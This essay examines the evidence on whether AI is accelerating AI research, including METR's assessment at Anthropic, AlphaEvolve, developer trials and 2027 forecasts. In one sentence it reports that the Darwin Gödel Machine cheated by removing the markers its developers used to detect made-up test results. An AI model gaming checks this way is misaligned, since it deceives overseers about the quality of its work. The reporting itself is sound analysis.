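Zuckerberg expected it to become possible to build an AI engineer about as good as a mid-level human one. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 and found they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their tasks to AI, mainly tedious ones. That helped people developing AI, but an engineer who could be trusted with only a fifth of the work would not pass for mid-level.

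### What AI improved in 2025

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and a second program runs and scores each new version. AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions and gives them to the models as a starting point for the next round.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up some of the code that trains Gemini. One important piece, which multiplies large tables of numbers, became 23% faster, and this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. So an AI system had improved its own training in a literal sense, although it would take about 69 further savings of 1% to halve the training time. People still chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs,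 and the method works only where a computer can score the results.

Other researchers let coding agents rewrite themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, edited its own tools and working methods over 80 rounds and tested each new version on programming problems. Its success rate rose from 20% to 50% on problems from SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test in several programming languages. A similar agent from the University of Bristol improved from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified.

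These are large gains, but the language model inside each agent stayed the same. The agents got better at using that model, for example by editing files more precisely or by comparing several solutions before choosing one. Engineers at AI companies had been making similar improvements by hand. The Darwin Gödel Machine also cheated at one point by removing the markers its developers used to detect made-up test results.

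AI has since become much better at this kind of work. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's real training code won't speed up nearly that much, because the company's engineers have presumably removed most of the waste already.

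### METR's trial of experienced developers

In early 2025, it was harder to tell whether AI helped its developers at all than most of them thought. METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects, which most of them had contributed to for years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available.

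| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| The developers' forecast | 24% less |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The developers had less to gain from an AI tool that lacked their detailed knowledge of the code. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and lost time reading, testing and correcting them. The tool might well have sped up people working on unfamiliar code or starting a new program. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but it is striking that they thought the AI had made them faster when they had just done the work themselves.

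METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

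### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Even a reliable trial of programmers would not show whether AI models were improving faster. METR needed data from inside an AI company to find that out, and Anthropic let METR staff examine some from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research.

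The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, studied scores for unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during their talks and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

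METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. When progress is steady, the score rises by about the same number of points each year. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed those assumptions, particularly about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

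The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reported. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast abilities are growing.

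Results from unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. Anthropic had finished training three such models since July, and METR dated each from the day most employees could use it. A sceptic could attribute the rise among released models to a single jump around Mythos, as thezvi notes, but the unreleased models continued the steeper trend. They are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

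Progress may have been unusually slow during METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's comparison period. Some of the later acceleration could therefore come from people discovering a new kind of model rather than from AI improving itself.

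METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure what did. One Anthropic researcher thought the biggest cause was probably hiring, and the staff had no agreed view of AI's share. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and METR couldn't publish most of the evidence behind it.

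AI mainly assisted human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers saw "signs of life", early results suggesting that this might change soon. METR found no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about such limits several times during the assessment.

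Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. How far the gain extends to messier work remains unknown.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast training methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

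Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons are believable, and the first would apply even if the second were false. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

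McCandlish also promised an analysis by Anthropic itself "in the coming weeks", but that phrase sets no date, so nobody can show that the company has missed it. The analysis would be most useful if it gave the index scores for each model and explained how the company separates AI's contribution from that of new staff. Another overall multiple without supporting data would add little.

In August, when Anthropic was about to sell shares and might have been expected to exaggerate its progress, its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold in a private version and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up above twofold plausible. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic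 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The company had a reason to boast but also a reason to be cautious in public, because its safety policy imposes extra obligations if research accelerates dramatically. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Discounting every company claim would have made the August figure even less accurate.

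### Why 12-fold productivity counted for little

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's employees estimated in October that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research really moved 12 times faster, a year's work would take a month.

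METR gave the figure very little weight. It came from informal Slack polls in which people voted by clicking an emoji, so they had probably not thought hard about the number. They were also estimating the effect on their own work rather than on the company's rate of progress.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticized one of Anthropic's more formal surveys, which the company had cited as evidence that an earlier model posed little risk. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also cited its earlier research on how badly people judge their own gains from AI.

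That kind of error can't explain the whole gap, though. The developers in the 2025 trial thought their tasks took 80% of the normal time, but the tasks took 119%, so the developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the 12-fold estimate by 1.5 still leaves a factor of eight.

The rest probably comes from work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the research process *s* times as fast and leaves the remainder unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

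1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

With *s* at 12 and *f* at 0.55, the overall speed-up is about two. Both estimates could be right if a little over half the process ran 12 times as fast and researchers spent the rest waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next. Even if that 55% took no time, the whole process would be only 2.2 times as fast.

The growth in code has to be discounted in a similar way before it can be used to measure progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines a day by the second quarter of 2026, and said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In an analysis published by METR (2026), one researcher assumed that coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and applied a standard economic formula, in which output rises by the code multiple raised to the power of coding's share. That gives 8^0.5, or a 2.8-fold gain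 per researcher, if today's lines are as useful as the old ones.

Progress also depends on computing power. If researchers and computing power matter equally, applying the formula again gives 2.8^0.5, or about 1.7. This is close to METR's estimate, but partly by luck, since setting both shares at 40% gives 1.4 and setting both at 60% gives 2.1.

Staff reports may still show the direction of change. According to a thread shared by a LessWrong user, wunan, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median twofold productivity gain in late 2025. The figure for Mythos in the spring was fourfold, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that the model was as valuable as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Anthropic asked different people different questions each time,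 so the series is rough, but reported productivity rose about sixfold in a year when the measured pace of progress did not quite double.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

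In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. He meant that AI helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than that AI builds them with little or no human work.

The two statements may be compatible. AI can contribute a great deal to a new model without making capabilities improve faster than before, for instance if each gain is harder to find than the last and AI's help only offsets the added difficulty. The lab's progress may also have sped up between the two statements, though a few weeks is a short time to detect that. Where they conflict, the October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured series, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview during a run of product launches.

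Google DeepMind measured itself, whereas METR, an outside body, measured Anthropic, and neither company has published enough data to put the two results on the same scale. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research, or the same analysis might find 1.2 at both companies. For now, the evidence that AI makes capabilities improve faster comes mostly from one company, and it is weak evidence that others in the industry have sped up too.

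Figures for the whole industry can mislead in another way, because total growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

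### The new forecast for 2027

METR's report led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's two main numbers lead to about this figure. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's part is

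1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Dividing the increase proportionally instead, as 1.9^0.8, gives 1.67. In *AI 2027*, AI does not boost research this much until about April 2027, so on this measure events were five months ahead of the scenario. In August the same group had judged that events overall were still behind the scenario.

In the August forecasts, a 1.7-fold boost by November was very unlikely, with a chance of less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. Part of the reason is that speeding up all progress is much harder than making employees more productive. If researchers and computing power matter equally, a 1.7-fold boost from better research labour alone requires researchers to become 2.9 times as productive.

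The group's model also depends on "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. Few of the simulated futures reached 1.7 by November 2026, and in those that did, AI usually already had the research taste of a median human researcher. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Until November, Kokotajlo's settings gave an even chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

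| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research boost per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the August model's simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

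The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use METR's estimate and the others use numbers that Anthropic supplied. According to thezvi, Todd also got dates in 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on research work, but this repeats one of the methods in the table, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The estimate of 1.7 for AI's boost is also very uncertain. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, the boost would be 1.24 using METR's lower figure of 1.3, 2.6 using its upper figure of 3, and 1.32 using the 1.4 from all developers' models. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the boost would be 1.45. Several of these values would have been unsurprising under the August model.

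A forecaster who trusted that model should have lowered their estimate because of it. Suppose the chance of a true boost of at least 1.7 was 4% beforehand, and that METR would produce a report like this one 60% of the time if the boost was that large and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the chance from 4% to only 20%. The ratio would have to be 24 to raise it to 50%.

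Lifland and his co-authors evidently decided that the model was at fault, and they had some grounds. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 several weeks before METR's report, so METR's result was not isolated. However, this makes the February 2027 date the weakest in the table. The model nearly ruled out what seems to have happened, so it is a poor tool for predicting what happens next, even with the simulations that disagree with the new evidence discarded.

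The forecast for 2027 is therefore possible but not well established. A reader could reasonably expect the research boost to keep growing and still think a superhuman AI researcher by the end of that year is much less likely than not. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to name an early date, is aiming for a model that can make research progress of its own by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

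### Too early, then too cautious

In 2025 even some careful forecasters overestimated how much AI would help with research. The economists and machine learning experts who predicted the result of METR's trial got even the direction of the effect wrong, and *AI 2027* started with too high an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research. In 2026 forecasters underestimated the speed-up instead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to thezvi, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. The AI Futures Project overestimated AI's effect and then underestimated it within about 16 months.

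By the end of 2025, nobody had shown that AI made capabilities grow faster, but this wasn't enough to conclude that self-improvement was a sales story. When a forecast fails in its first year, the probability given to later years remains. Someone who had put 10% on 2025, 30% on 2026 and 60% on later or never should have moved to 33% for 2026, because 0.3/0.9 is 0.33. The estimate should fall only if the reason for the failure also applies to the following year, as a missing part for a robot might. Here the main obstacle was that coding agents were not yet good enough, and they were improving quickly on a measured trend.

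Judging the 2027 forecast requires a better question than its own definition provides, because the definition describes a choice between a company's human and AI researchers that no company will ever make. A judge could instead ask whether an outside evaluator with access to internal data will report, by 31 December 2027, that AI systems chose and ran most of the experiments behind a leading model without people selecting each one. The judge should also decide in advance what happens if the company redacts the answer. Given METR's experience at Anthropic, it would be better to agree with the company before the work begins that the evaluator can publish a bare yes or no, although counting a redaction as "no" would be simpler.
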